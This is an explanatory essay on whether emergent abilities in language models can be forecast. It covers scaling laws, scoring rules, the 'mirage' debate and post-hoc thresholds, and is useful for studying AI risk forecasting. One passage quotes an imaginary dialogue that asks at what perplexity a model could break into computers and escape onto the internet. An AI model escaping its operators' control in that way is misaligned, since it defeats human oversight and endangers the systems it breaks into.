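# Can capability thresholds chosen after a jump support forecasts of emergence?

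## What it means for an ability to emerge, and what the threshold marks

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers split a very large body of writing into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the program's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well. Nobody writes rules for arithmetic or translation into it. Those abilities are by-products of training, and developers discover them by testing. Developers usually train a family of models, with one design at several sizes, and on most tests the scores rise steadily with size. On some tests, every small model does about as well as random guessing, and then a larger one does far better. Researchers call an ability that appears this way emergent, and the point at which it appears its threshold.

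The practical worry is being surprised by a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting flaws in critical software. Some researchers argue that the jump in scores comes from the scoring rule and disappears under a more lenient one. Critics reply that researchers chose the lenient rule only after seeing the jump.

### Loss and scaling laws

Training lowers one number, the loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability $p$ to the token that came next, its loss at that position is $-\ln p$, which is about 0.69 when $p$ is one half and about 3.0 when $p$ is one in twenty. The average over a long stretch of unseen text is the cross-entropy loss.

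Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of up to 23 billion tokens and found that the loss falls along a strikingly regular curve, a power law:

$$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{\alpha_N}, \qquad \alpha_N \approx 0.076.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $N_c$ is a fitted constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or 0.95, whether the model starts with a million parameters or a billion. Similar laws hold for training data and for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training (measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs). The exponent for compute is only about 0.05, so halving the loss by increasing compute alone would take roughly a million times as much compute, if the law held that far. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the compute law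 over eight orders of magnitude.

The law cannot hold all the way to zero loss, because no predictor can guess every next word. Later versions therefore add a floor, $L_\infty$, giving $L = L_\infty + AC^{-\alpha}$ in the notation of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). The power law is an empirical regularity that fits very well, but according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it is still unclear why the loss follows one.

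Equal multiples of scale bring equal proportional improvements, so researchers plot scale on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right multiplies the size by a fixed amount. If the loss is on a logarithmic axis too, a power law becomes a straight line (once any floor is subtracted). A logarithmic axis also spreads out models of very different sizes. GPT-3, the family of eight models described in OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), runs from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and the second largest model has 13 billion. An ordinary axis would squeeze seven of the eight into its leftmost thirteenth. But a logarithmic axis can make an enormous increase look small. The single step from the 13 billion model to the 175 billion one is a more than thirteenfold increase in size.

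### From outputs to a score

The loss measures how well a model predicts text in general. Researchers test separately whether the model can add, using a benchmark, which consists of a fixed set of problems, a format for posing them, and a rule that gives each output a numerical score.

For its simple test of three-digit addition, OpenAI drew two whole numbers at random from 0 to 999 and asked for their sum in plain English, for example what 556 plus 497 is. The prompt began with solved examples in the few-shot setting and had none in the zero-shot setting. Under the exact-match scoring rule, only a fully correct answer earned credit, so 1,052, which is one too low, scored the same as a refusal. Every model was given 2,000 such problems, and its score is the percentage it got right.

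The few-shot scores, from the smallest model to the largest, were 0.15, 0.45, 0.30, 0.55, 0.75, 0.90, 8.40 and 80.4 percent.

A program that always replied "999", the most common sum, would score about 0.1 percent, so the smallest model's score is roughly what guessing would give. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gives 25 percent, so "near random" means different scores on different tests. The sixth model's 0.90 percent is several times better than guessing, but it would be too small to see on a plot that runs from 0 to 100.

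### Sharp and unpredictable are different claims

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) define an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. Most later work uses this definition. They add that performance stays near random until scale reaches a critical threshold and then rises well above random, so nobody could have predicted the ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models.

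CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer that the one-sentence definition includes neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper relies on both. Suppose a family of models scores 5, 15, 25 and 35 percent at successive sizes, and someone counts the ability as present from 30 percent upward. The ability then meets the definition because it is absent in the smaller models and present in the largest, even though a straight line through the earlier scores would have predicted it. Wei and colleagues clearly don't mean cases like that, so they need the sharp rise, which the definition omits, to exclude them.

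Sharpness is a property of a finished curve, and one can put a number on it. The team behind BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models, proposed a measure under the name "breakthroughness". As *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives it, for scores $y_i$ in order of model scale,

$$B = \frac{I(y)}{\text{RootMedianSquare}(\{y_{i+1}-y_i\}_i)},$$

where $I(y)$ is the gap between the highest and the lowest score, with a minus sign if the lowest comes at the larger scale. The denominator is the size of a typical step from one model to the next. A perfectly steady climb over eight models gives $B = 7$. GPT-3's few-shot scores on three-digit addition give 321. On two-digit addition, where the 13-billion model already gets 55.5 percent and the largest gets everything right, the same eight models give about 33.

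That calculation requires the whole curve, because the sharpness for three-digit addition comes entirely from the two largest models. Without them, $B$ drops to 3.75, which is less than the 5 that a steady climb over six models would give.

Unlike sharpness, unpredictability depends on the forecaster as well as the curve, because it depends on which results the forecaster had and what method they applied to them. Wei and colleagues liken emergence to a phase transition, which can be both abrupt and predictable. Water freezes abruptly, but anyone with a thermometer and a table of freezing points can predict when it will freeze. A score can also rise gradually along a path that nobody would have predicted. Showing that a jump is smooth or sharp therefore doesn't establish whether anyone could have forecast it.

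The claim about prediction rules out only "simply extrapolating" the small models' scores on the same task. Some other quantity, or a more sophisticated method, might still have given warning.

Still, plain extrapolation has misled people, and Wei and colleagues give a good example. Even the largest GPT-3 model scored at chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers, who knew the system as well as anybody did, suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame, and proposed training a different kind of model at comparable size. PaLM, a later Google model without the architectural changes they had suggested, scored clearly above chance once it reached 540 billion parameters.

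The word "emergence" has an older and more demanding meaning in the study of complex systems. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell use it for a reorganization inside a system that allows a new and often shorter description, which can predict what the system does next without the microscopic detail. A steep benchmark curve alone is not evidence of such a reorganization. But the dispute about forecasting is almost entirely about benchmark curves, so the behavioural sense of Wei and colleagues is the relevant one.

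### Two things called a threshold

Three-digit addition is the standard example of an emergent ability, but reported thresholds for it differ. Wei and colleagues plot scores on a BIG-bench arithmetic benchmark that mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3's score rises above the floor at about $2\cdot10^{22}$ FLOPs (13 billion parameters), while the score of LaMDA, a Google model family, does so at about $10^{23}$ FLOPs (68 billion parameters). Their list of emergent abilities also has an entry for three-digit addition and subtraction alone, based on OpenAI's own results, which puts GPT-3's threshold at 13 billion parameters as well. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* described the change as the flip of a switch, with GPT-3 suddenly able to add at 13 billion parameters.

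That model got 8.4 percent of the sums right on OpenAI's own test, so *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* places the "significant jump" one model later, between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

Nobody has made a mistake here. Wei and colleagues ask where the score first rises clearly above guessing, and OpenAI's researchers ask where the model becomes usually right. "Threshold" is covering two separate things. One is the pass mark, the score at which somebody counts a model as having the ability. The other is the crossing point, the scale at which a family of models reaches that score. Move the pass mark and the crossing point moves with it, as the few-shot addition scores show:

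| Pass mark | Smallest GPT-3 model that reaches it | Where the crossing point lies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | the fourth smallest | between the third and fourth models |
| 5% | 13 billion parameters | between 6.7 and 13 billion |
| 50% | 175 billion parameters | between 13 and 175 billion |
| 90% | none | above 175 billion, if anywhere |

(The top row is mostly noise. The third and fourth models differ by five correct answers out of 2,000, and the second model missed the mark by one.)

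Researchers can choose the pass mark at any time, even before any model exists, much as a school decides that 60 percent is a pass. Once the task, the scoring rule, the pass mark and the family of models are set, the crossing point is a fact about those models, which researchers have to find by training and testing. They can usually only narrow it down to a range between two model sizes. GPT-3 has no member between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so if the family crosses a 50 percent pass mark between those sizes, the crossing point could lie anywhere in a thirteenfold range.

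The crossing point also depends on the model family and how it was trained. Wei and colleagues say it is not a fixed property of the ability. They count 14 BIG-bench tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beats chance while LaMDA at 137 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion stay near it, and they suggest better training data and design differences as possible reasons. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), three more recent models of 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 98.5 and 100 percent on simple addition. The test is not OpenAI's, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but language models clearly don't need 13 billion parameters to learn to add.

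### What an analyst can choose after seeing the results

The pass mark is one of at least five decisions behind a statement such as "addition emerges at 13 billion parameters", and an analyst can make all of them after seeing the scores.

- Which task to plot. OpenAI ran ten arithmetic tests on GPT-3, and they don't look alike: the largest model gets 100 percent on two-digit addition, 80.4 on three-digit, 25.5 on four-digit and about 9 on five-digit. Bundling several operations into one benchmark, as BIG-bench does, gives yet another curve.
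- How to measure success. Exact match is one rule, and credit for each correct digit is another. The format of the prompt matters as well. The largest GPT-3 scores 34.2 percent on three-digit addition with no examples in the prompt and 65.5 percent with one, so it fails a 50 percent pass mark in the first format and clears it in the second.
- Where to put the pass mark.
- What to use as the axis. Parameters and compute usually give curves of similar shape within one family, but they can disagree between families. Gopher and Chinchilla, two models from DeepMind, both get well above guessing on a broad set of exam questions at around $5\cdot10^{23}$ FLOPs. Counted in parameters, that is 280 billion for Gopher and 70 billion for Chinchilla. An analyst can also put the model's loss on the axis in place of its size, or swap the logarithmic axis for an ordinary one. On an ordinary axis of parameters,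 all eight of GPT-3's addition scores fall within three percentage points of a straight line through zero. (This is less impressive than it sounds, since seven of the points sit bunched at one end.)
- What shape of curve to fit. A straight line, a power law and an S-curve can all pass close to the same few points and then diverge beyond them. Six of GPT-3's eight addition scores are below 1 percent, and scores like that do very little to fix how steep an S-curve is or where it turns upward.

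These choices multiply the number of possible analyses. Ten arithmetic tests in three prompt formats give 30 curves for one model family. Two scoring rules, three pass marks, three axes and three curve shapes would turn those into 1,620 possible analyses. Many would be near-duplicates, but there would still be enough for some to look like successful forecasts.

People can settle on a threshold after a jump without acting in bad faith. Someone has to make all of these choices before there is a curve to look at, and most of the options are defensible. But if OpenAI had announced a task, a scoring rule and a 50 percent pass mark before training its largest model, and had named a size at which the family would reach that mark, the result could have proved the announcement wrong. It can't do that when the choices are made afterwards. Some late choices may weaken a claim to have predicted the jump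 more than others, and how much each one does so still has to be worked out. Picking the pass mark late, for example, might do less harm than picking the task late, or more.

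## How a change of measure turns a jump into a smooth curve

The scoring rule has caused more argument than any other choice an analyst can make after seeing the results. Wei and colleagues themselves warned that scoring long answers by exact match could make many small gains look like one sudden one. They thought this was an incomplete explanation at best, because abilities also emerge on classification tests, where a model only has to pick an option. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, went further and attributed the jumps primarily to the scoring rule, starting their argument with some simple algebra.

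### Small gains, multiplied

Suppose that a model family's loss per token on some task falls as a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

$$\ell(N) = (N/c)^{a}, \qquad a < 0,$$

where $c$ is the size at which the loss equals 1. (The power law is only for illustration, and any smooth decline would do.) Since the loss is $-\ln p$, the probability of the correct token is

$$p(N) = \exp\left(-(N/c)^{a}\right).$$

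It climbs gradually towards 1 as the model grows.

Suppose the correct answer is $L$ tokens long. Exact match requires every token to be right, so if the chance of getting one token right doesn't depend on the others, the expected score is about $p^L$. Token edit distance is the smallest number of token replacements, insertions and deletions that would turn the output into the correct answer, so 0 is perfect. If we ignore insertions and deletions, its expected value is about $L(1-p)$.

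Take an answer of ten tokens and $a = -0.5$, which means that a hundredfold increase in size cuts the loss to a tenth.

| Size relative to $c$ | Chance of a correct token | Exact match | Token edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.3 |

Between the first two rows, the number of wrong tokens drops from about six to fewer than three. This is the biggest improvement in the table by edit distance, yet exact match rises only to 4 percent. In the next step, exact match rises by 33 percentage points, while edit distance improves by less than two tokens. Both columns score the same outputs from the same models, so moving from the third column to the fourth only re-describes the jump, using a measure that makes it look smooth.

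The exact-match column repeats the per-token column two rows later (0.37, then 0.73) because raising $p$ to the power $L$ multiplies the loss by $L$. In this model, that has the same effect as shrinking every member of the family by a factor of $L^{1/|a|}$, here $10^2 = 100$. On a logarithmic axis, the exact-match curve therefore has the same shape as the single-token curve, shifted right by a factor of 100. It is no steeper, but it looks more sudden because the long flat stretch at its foot now falls among the sizes that developers train and plot. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) derives the same shift for answers with several fields that must all be correct. In the paper's test on a panel of recent language models, exact match on such an answer stayed near zero until a single system rose above that level, while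 a graded score rose smoothly.

Wide gaps between model sizes, like the one below the largest GPT-3 model, make a jump look sharper because a rise spread over the whole gap appears as a single step.

The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. One missed carry can spoil two digits at once. When errors cluster this way, exact match falls more slowly with length than $p^L$. If the tokens in an answer were always all right or all wrong together, exact match would equal $p$ and the shift would disappear. Schaeffer and colleagues defend the approximation by arguing that its curves look like the published ones.

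### Arithmetic, BIG-bench and pictures

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered outside users in March 2023, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. The algebra yields three predictions, all of which held. Switching from exact match to edit distance should smooth the curve. Longer answers should lower exact match geometrically and increase edit distance roughly in proportion to their length. And on a bigger test, small models should score above zero even under exact match. On answers of four or five digits, exact match jumped as the models grew, while edit distance, computed from the same outputs, improved steadily.

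Four sizes are not many, though, and the last two differ by a factor of 26. OpenAI's earlier results on three-digit addition cover eight sizes and allow a stricter test. If exact match is $p^L$, then minus its logarithm is $L(N/c)^a$, which is also a power law. The three largest models fit one quite well. Their scores of 0.90, 8.40 and 80.4 percent imply an exponent of about −0.97 for the first step and −0.93 for the second. But if the same power law held for the 2.7-billion-parameter model, it would get fewer than one sum in 50,000 right, and it got 15 out of 2,000. Perhaps the small models get some sums right by producing numbers of roughly the right size, which the formula doesn't account for. Or perhaps their loss on addition fell slowly at first and then much faster, in which case the scoring rule doesn't fully explain the jump. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.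 An exponent near −0.95 is also about twelve times as steep as the one Kaplan and colleagues found for text in general, so the general scaling law doesn't give the curve for addition.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, questions whether edit distance measures arithmetic at all. It notes that the sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and that an answer of 2,724 is one edit away but wrong by 7,000. Conversely, if each digit is a token, an answer of 9,999 when the sum is 10,000 is five edits away but wrong by only one. This is a good reason not to grade arithmetic by edit distance. Even so, the outputs were changing well before exact-match accuracy did. But the change need not have been progress in addition, because a model that only learns to give answers of the right length with a plausible first digit also gets closer to the target.

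The other model families with reported jumps were closed to outsiders at the time, so for the second test Schaeffer and colleagues used published results on BIG-bench. By the breakthroughness formula, at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred measures ever show a jump. The formula only suggests emergence, so they also used hand-labelled cases from Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, which includes 67 BIG-bench tasks. In those cases, jumps appear under 4 of the 39 measures, and exact match and multiple-choice grade account for more than 92 percent of the jumps.

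Multiple-choice grade gives 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option, and 0 otherwise. With two options, a model that goes from 49 to 51 percent on the right one goes from 0 to 1. There is no long product here, only a cut-off. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the general form,

$$A_s = \mathbb{P}\{Z_s > \tau\},$$

where $Z_s$ is a score that changes gradually with scale $s$, $\tau$ is the cut-off, and $A_s$ is the share of cases in which the score exceeds it. This is how Schaeffer's team can answer the objection about classification tests.

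The significance of the 92 percent figure depends on what share of all BIG-bench scores come from those two measures. If nine in ten did, we would expect about nine in ten jumps to appear under them, whatever caused the jumps. The stronger evidence is that BIG-bench often scores the same task with several measures, and jumps rarely appear under the others.

LaMDA's outputs were available through BIG-bench, so Schaeffer and colleagues could also rescore them directly. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumps, the jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score instead. For a two-way choice, the Brier score is the squared gap between 1 and the probability on the correct option, so raising that probability from 49 to 51 percent lowers the score only from 0.26 to 0.24.

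*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that a Brier score can improve without any learning about the questions. On a four-option test with the correct answers spread evenly, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option has an average squared error, summed over the options, of 1.5. A model that always puts a quarter on each option has half that error, 0.75, though it is also just guessing.

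Something like this happened on three multiple-choice tasks, where Wei and colleagues found that larger LaMDA models gave less extreme probabilities, which improved the loss on both right and wrong options. The two losses separated only at a certain scale, and the score rose substantially as they separated. So part of the smooth improvement on those tasks did not reflect a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

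For the third test, Schaeffer's team tried to produce jumps in image models, where to their knowledge nobody had seen any. They trained small autoencoders, networks that squeeze a picture through a narrow layer and then rebuild it, on a standard collection of photographs. The average squared error of the rebuilt pictures fell smoothly as the narrow layer widened. The team then defined a new measure as the share of pictures whose error was below a cut-off. With certain cut-offs, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability to reconstruct images all at once. Networks that classify handwritten characters and digits produced similar curves when the team gave credit only for classifying every item in a set correctly.

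These experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a jump by itself, but not that one did so in the published cases, because the team chose the cut-offs and the set sizes to get the effect.

### Tests too small to register progress

The size of the test is a separate problem from the scoring rule, though each can make the other worse. A test of $n$ questions cannot produce a score between 0 and $1/n$, a limit that Schaeffer and colleagues call its resolution. In the worked example, the smallest model gets about one answer in 22,000 exactly right, so it will almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 questions and usually will on a test of 2,000. The next model, at 4 percent, will score zero on a 20-question test about two times in five. Edit distance needs a much smaller test, because a ten-token answer offers ten separate chances to observe an error.

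When they generated more arithmetic problems, every GPT-3 model they tested scored above chance on both tasks, even under exact match, so the small models could do some of the sums.

But extra questions only replace a zero with a number that is still too small to see on a linear axis. Schaeffer's team show smooth improvement under exact match on a plot with a logarithmic vertical axis. The larger test therefore counters the claim that small models are at chance, but it leaves the steep part of the curve where it was.

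Noise can also look like a jump. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 measures for each and about ten model families. That gives about 88,000 combinations, which the paper rounds up to a million, and a few would look like breakthroughs by chance.

### Cases that resist

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, accepts that some jumps become smooth under another measure but denies that all of them do. One of his examples is a BIG-bench task on transliterating from the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the cross-entropy loss itself has a large kink. The algebra assumes that the loss falls smoothly and that the scoring rule produces the jump, so the scoring rule can't be the whole cause here.

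Wei and colleagues plotted LaMDA's loss on six emergent BIG-bench tasks. On all six, the loss improved at model sizes where the ordinary score was still close to chance, which supports Schaeffer's argument. But on the three tasks with free-form answers, the loss curve also had a kink where the score began to rise sharply. The kink is milder for arithmetic than for transliteration.

Wei also points to measures that give partial credit and still rise sharply at the same scale. The tasks are arithmetic, phonetic transliteration and a test on the periodic table, and the measures include BLEU and ROUGE, which reward words and runs of words shared with the target. This evidence is weaker than it looks, and much weaker than the kink in the transliteration loss. BLEU takes a geometric mean of the matches for runs of one, two, three and four words, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Schaeffer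 and colleagues note that a correct three-word answer can score 0 because it contains no run of four. In their simulations, ROUGE-L-Sum, a version of ROUGE, falls sharply as the error rate per token rises from 5 to 10 percent. In arithmetic, the answer is a single number, so a measure that counts matching words can give little or no partial credit.

A score that falls before it rises is even harder to fit in. Under the algebra, $p$, the chance of getting each token right, always increases with model size, so $p^L$ must increase too. A steadily improving $p$ therefore doesn't explain the tasks Wei cites on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then rises sharply.

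Sometimes the smooth curve from a softer measure doesn't track the ability at all. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that on a word-unscrambling task, exact match jumps, while edit distance improves at first and then goes flat. Edit distance also separates easy items from hard ones poorly and is only loosely related to exact match.

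Randomness in training can also produce sudden jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trains models of the same size from different random initial settings, or seeds, and finds that the results can form two clusters, with some runs performing well and others badly. As scale grows, the share of successful runs changes gradually. Developers usually train only one model of each size, so their results can show either a smooth trend or a jump, depending on the seeds. The pattern persists when the researchers measure a continuous loss.

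*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews the later evidence and concludes that the choice of measure explains only some reported cases of emergence, since sharp transitions also occur in continuous measures and in losses on single examples. Schaeffer's team softened their position between versions of their paper. The preprint of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* called the choice of measure "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, while the conference version called it "possibly responsible for some". Both versions say that nothing in the paper rules out emergent abilities in language models. Stanford HAI's news piece is blunter, quoting Schaeffer as saying that the mirage exists only because of the programmers' choice of metric.

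### Tasks that need every step to be right

Even where a change of measure fully explains a jump, the smooth measure isn't necessarily the one to care about. Wei argues that someone who asks for 15 plus 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and of little use for judging whether the model can add.

In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, on Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jumps increases gradually with training, while the probability of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. For example, suppose the jumps vary around their average with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. About 2 percent of attempts succeed at an average of 90 centimetres, half at one metre, and about 98 percent at 110 centimetres. Jump height is a good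 smooth measure, but somebody who wants to know whether the athlete will clear the hurdle needs the probability of success.

Barak's main argument concerns tasks with many steps. A long chain of reasoning succeeds only if every step goes right, so its probability of success behaves like the chance that $k$ coins all land heads. Schaeffer's team used the same formula, $p^L$, to explain the jump away, but for Barak it describes the real difficulty of the task. For example, a program that is correct in 97 percent of its lines may not run at all.

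*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a 2025 paper on tasks that take many steps, turns the relation round and asks how long a task a model can complete. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, a model finishes $H$ steps with probability $p^H$, so the longest task it completes half the time has

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

steps. At 99 percent accuracy per step that is about 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent about 693. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would barely show on a benchmark of single steps, makes the feasible task ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this to argue that short tests can understate the practical value of further investment in compute. The calculation assumes that accuracy stays constant and that no later step repairs an earlier mistake, so the exact lengths deserve little trust.

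A sharp jump in score can therefore result from the scoring rule and still accurately record when a model becomes useful or dangerous. The algebra explains why steady improvement can look like a jump on tasks that allow no mistakes, but not whether anyone could have located the jump in advance. Schaeffer's team applied edit distance to arithmetic jumps that had already been published. Barak doubts prediction in general, because people often can't break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until they have solved it. He writes in Windows on Theory that even with a precise forecast of the loss, researchers may not be able to tell which new tasks a model will solve that one trained with a tenth of the compute can't.

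## The argument that a smooth curve drawn afterwards predicts nothing

Schaeffer and colleagues describe the improvement they found under softer measures as "smooth, continuous, predictable". Sanmi Koyejo, the paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that the transition is "much more predictable than people give it credit for". Matthew Barnett, who posted the paper to the discussion forum LessWrong in May 2023, explained that predictability would matter because it would let people forecast dangerous AI abilities instead of being surprised by them. Several readers objected that anyone can see that a finished curve is smooth, but a forecaster has to work before the later results are in.

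### The inverse-function argument

The objection rests on simple mathematics. Let $x$ be scale on a logarithmic axis, and let $f(x)$ be a model's score at that scale.

1. For any increasing curve $f$, some transformation $g$ makes it straight. One that always works is the inverse of $f$, which takes a score and returns the scale at which the models reach it.
2. An analyst knows $g$ only over the scores that models have already reached.
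3. To say where a family of models will reach 50 percent, the analyst needs $g(0.5)$, and $g(0.5)$ is the crossing point itself.

Straightening an observed curve therefore yields no forecast.

Since $g(f(x)) = x$, a plot of the transformed score against scale is a straight line whatever the shape of $f$. Suppose four models, each ten times the size of the one before, score 1, 2, 3 and 90 percent. An analyst can redraw the vertical axis so that these scores are evenly spaced, and the four points then lie on a line. If the fourth model had scored 4 or 60 percent, a different axis would also have produced a line. Before anyone trains the fourth model, the analyst doesn't know which score to write at the fourth mark, which is what a forecast would have to supply.

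The first premise is mathematically true, but only for scores that keep rising. On a flat stretch, many model sizes share one score, so there is no inverse. On the tasks Wei cites where the score falls before it rises, two sizes can share a score. These exceptions don't help the defenders much, since a curve that nobody can straighten is no easier to extrapolate. The third premise is true by definition. If the argument has a weak point, it is the claim that an analyst can learn $g$ only from the curve being straightened.

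### Who makes the argument

In the LessWrong discussion of Schaeffer and colleagues, a defender of the paper wrote that it would be extremely important if one could straighten any measure and then predict when it would reach a threshold. A critic replied, "without the benefit of hindsight, which reparameterization, exactly...?" (A reparameterization is a redrawn axis, such as the one $g$ gives.) Another commenter separated straightening from prediction, arguing that straightening a curve in retrospect is always easy and has no bearing on whether anyone can predict it.

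One participant in the thread cited a 2021 argument about whether GPT-3 had broken with the trend in language models' perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 3.0 gives a perplexity of about 20, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. One side said that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the existing trend line on a standard test text. The pseudonymous writer Gwern answered with an imaginary dialogue between a questioner and a forecaster who draws such lines. The questioner asks at what perplexity a model could break into computers and escape onto the internet. The forecaster doesn't know, but can extend the line. The forecaster also has no idea whether models will start to learn from a few examples in the prompt at 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 billion parameters. Asked why perplexity is the right measure, the forecaster admits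 that researchers picked it from many others after seeing that it worked.

Gwern's target, perplexity, differs a little from the redrawn curves of 2023. It was an established measure whose trend people had extrapolated successfully, but Gwern's forecaster has no rule for converting a perplexity value into a list of things a model can do. A redrawn curve for addition has the opposite weakness, because it measures a particular task but its axis may have been fitted to the result. Forecasting an ability requires both a trend that someone can extend and a way to convert it into abilities that doesn't depend on already knowing the result.

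Wei wrote in 2023 that a smooth surrogate measure would be very significant if it let researchers predict the score that matters, such as exact match. His test is to use the small models to predict the large model's cross-entropy loss on the task, then convert that loss into an exact-match score. At the time, he had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could do this. That included his own work, because he and his co-authors had found an early improvement in loss but couldn't use it to predict the jump from the smaller models. He also denied that the only problem was having too few model sizes. With enough sizes the rise would presumably look continuous, but extending the flat part would still not show where the rise begins.

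Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected more specifically in Quanta Magazine that the 2023 paper doesn't explain how to predict which measures will improve abruptly, or when, and "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable." The objection about "which" seems too strong, because the paper does say that jumps tend to appear in measures that require a whole string of correct tokens or apply a cut-off. Li is right about "when", since the paper doesn't say at what scale the jump will come.

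### Transformations that don't come from the jump

The 2023 transformation follows from the length of the answer, so it is a counterexample to the second premise as it stands. Exact match on an answer of $L$ tokens is about $p^L$, so taking the $L$-th root gives back $p$, the chance of getting one token right. Nobody has to see a jump to know this, and the rule holds for scores that no model has reached. For a five-token answer, a 50 percent pass mark on exact match corresponds to

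$$p = 0.5^{1/5} \approx 0.87.$$

If token errors are independent, a model's accuracy on a whole answer is its per-token accuracy raised to the number of tokens. A model that gets 90 percent of single tokens right should therefore get about 59 percent of five-token answers right. An analyst could have written down this rule before the first model existed. Schaeffer and colleagues used it to make their prediction about longer answers, and that prediction could have failed.

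But this predicts one score of a model from another score of the same model. To forecast the crossing point, the analyst still has to predict the model size at which $p$ will reach 0.87, and the answer's length doesn't help with that. The third premise now applies to the curve for $p$. The analyst still has to extrapolate, but is better off than before because $p$ may be changing visibly while exact match is still near zero.

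GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition show how much the choice of transformation matters. An analyst might try to predict the next score from those of the models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, which were 0.90 and 8.40 percent. Any two points lie on a line, so these scores fit a straight line equally well under every transformation.

| What the analyst assumes is a straight line on a logarithmic size axis | Predicted size at 50% | Predicted score at 175 billion |
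|---|---|---|
| The score itself | 510 billion | 38% |
| The logarithm of the score | 22 billion | over 100%, which is impossible |
| The log-odds of the score, which gives an S-curve | 26 billion | 99.9% |
| The logarithm of minus the logarithm of the score, as the 2023 model implies | 48 billion | 82% |

The 175-billion model scored 80.4 percent. The forecast in the last row is within two points of that, across a thirteenfold increase in size. The calculation doesn't include the answer's length, which only multiplies the loss and doesn't change the slope. The formula has a reason behind it, and a person who trusted it in 2020 would have made a very good forecast.

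An analyst could also easily have trusted the formula and got the forecast wrong. If the line is drawn through the 2.7-billion and 13-billion models instead, the same formula puts the crossing point at about 250 billion parameters and predicts 45 percent for the largest model. The formula doesn't specify which models to use. One could defend using the two nearest models, or using as many as possible, and it is hard to be sure which would have seemed more sensible before the answer was known. So the critic's question still applies to the choice of points, which hindsight can influence even when a theory supplies the transformation without it.

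Another source for $g$ is a different model family. In the 2021 argument, one participant granted that somebody who had watched the same history on a few other planets could have used smooth trends to predict all the important jumps. Observations of several model families offer a similar kind of comparison. Someone who used GPT-3's crossing point on the BIG-bench arithmetic benchmark to forecast LaMDA's would have been off by a factor of about five in training compute, which is close enough for some purposes. But such forecasts are possible only for abilities that some family already has, and people most want warning of abilities that no model has shown yet.

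### Natural and ad hoc measures

Much of the LessWrong exchange was about whether the softer measures are natural. The critic thought emergence is interesting because it appears under the measures people choose before they know the results of scaling up. People chose accuracy without thinking about scale, and it often matches what they get rewarded for in real life. Nobody designed the BIG-bench tasks to display emergence, and the original authors hadn't highlighted most of the first dozen or so examples. Edit distance on arithmetic answers, by contrast, looked to the critic like a measure somebody had found to make one particular jump go away, with a different measure for the next jump.

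The defender answered that partial credit for nearly correct answers is an obvious idea, which someone could easily want before hearing of emergence. Teachers mark many tests right or wrong because careful marking takes a lot of work and because they can't see the probability a pupil assigns to each option, but neither reason applies to a language model. The defender accepted a weak presumption in favour of accuracy and multiple-choice grade, because they came first, but thought exact match rather unnatural.

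The critic calls a measure "natural" if somebody picked it before seeing the result, while the defender calls it natural if it makes sense on its own terms. The Brier score does well by both standards, at least on BIG-bench, where it was already an available measure. The log-probability of the correct answer does too. Wei notes that the BIG-bench paper had shown log-probability improving smoothly with scale a year before the mirage paper. It is therefore unfair to say that these two measures were invented after the fact. That objection fits edit distance on arithmetic better, though the idea of partial credit is much older than the dispute.

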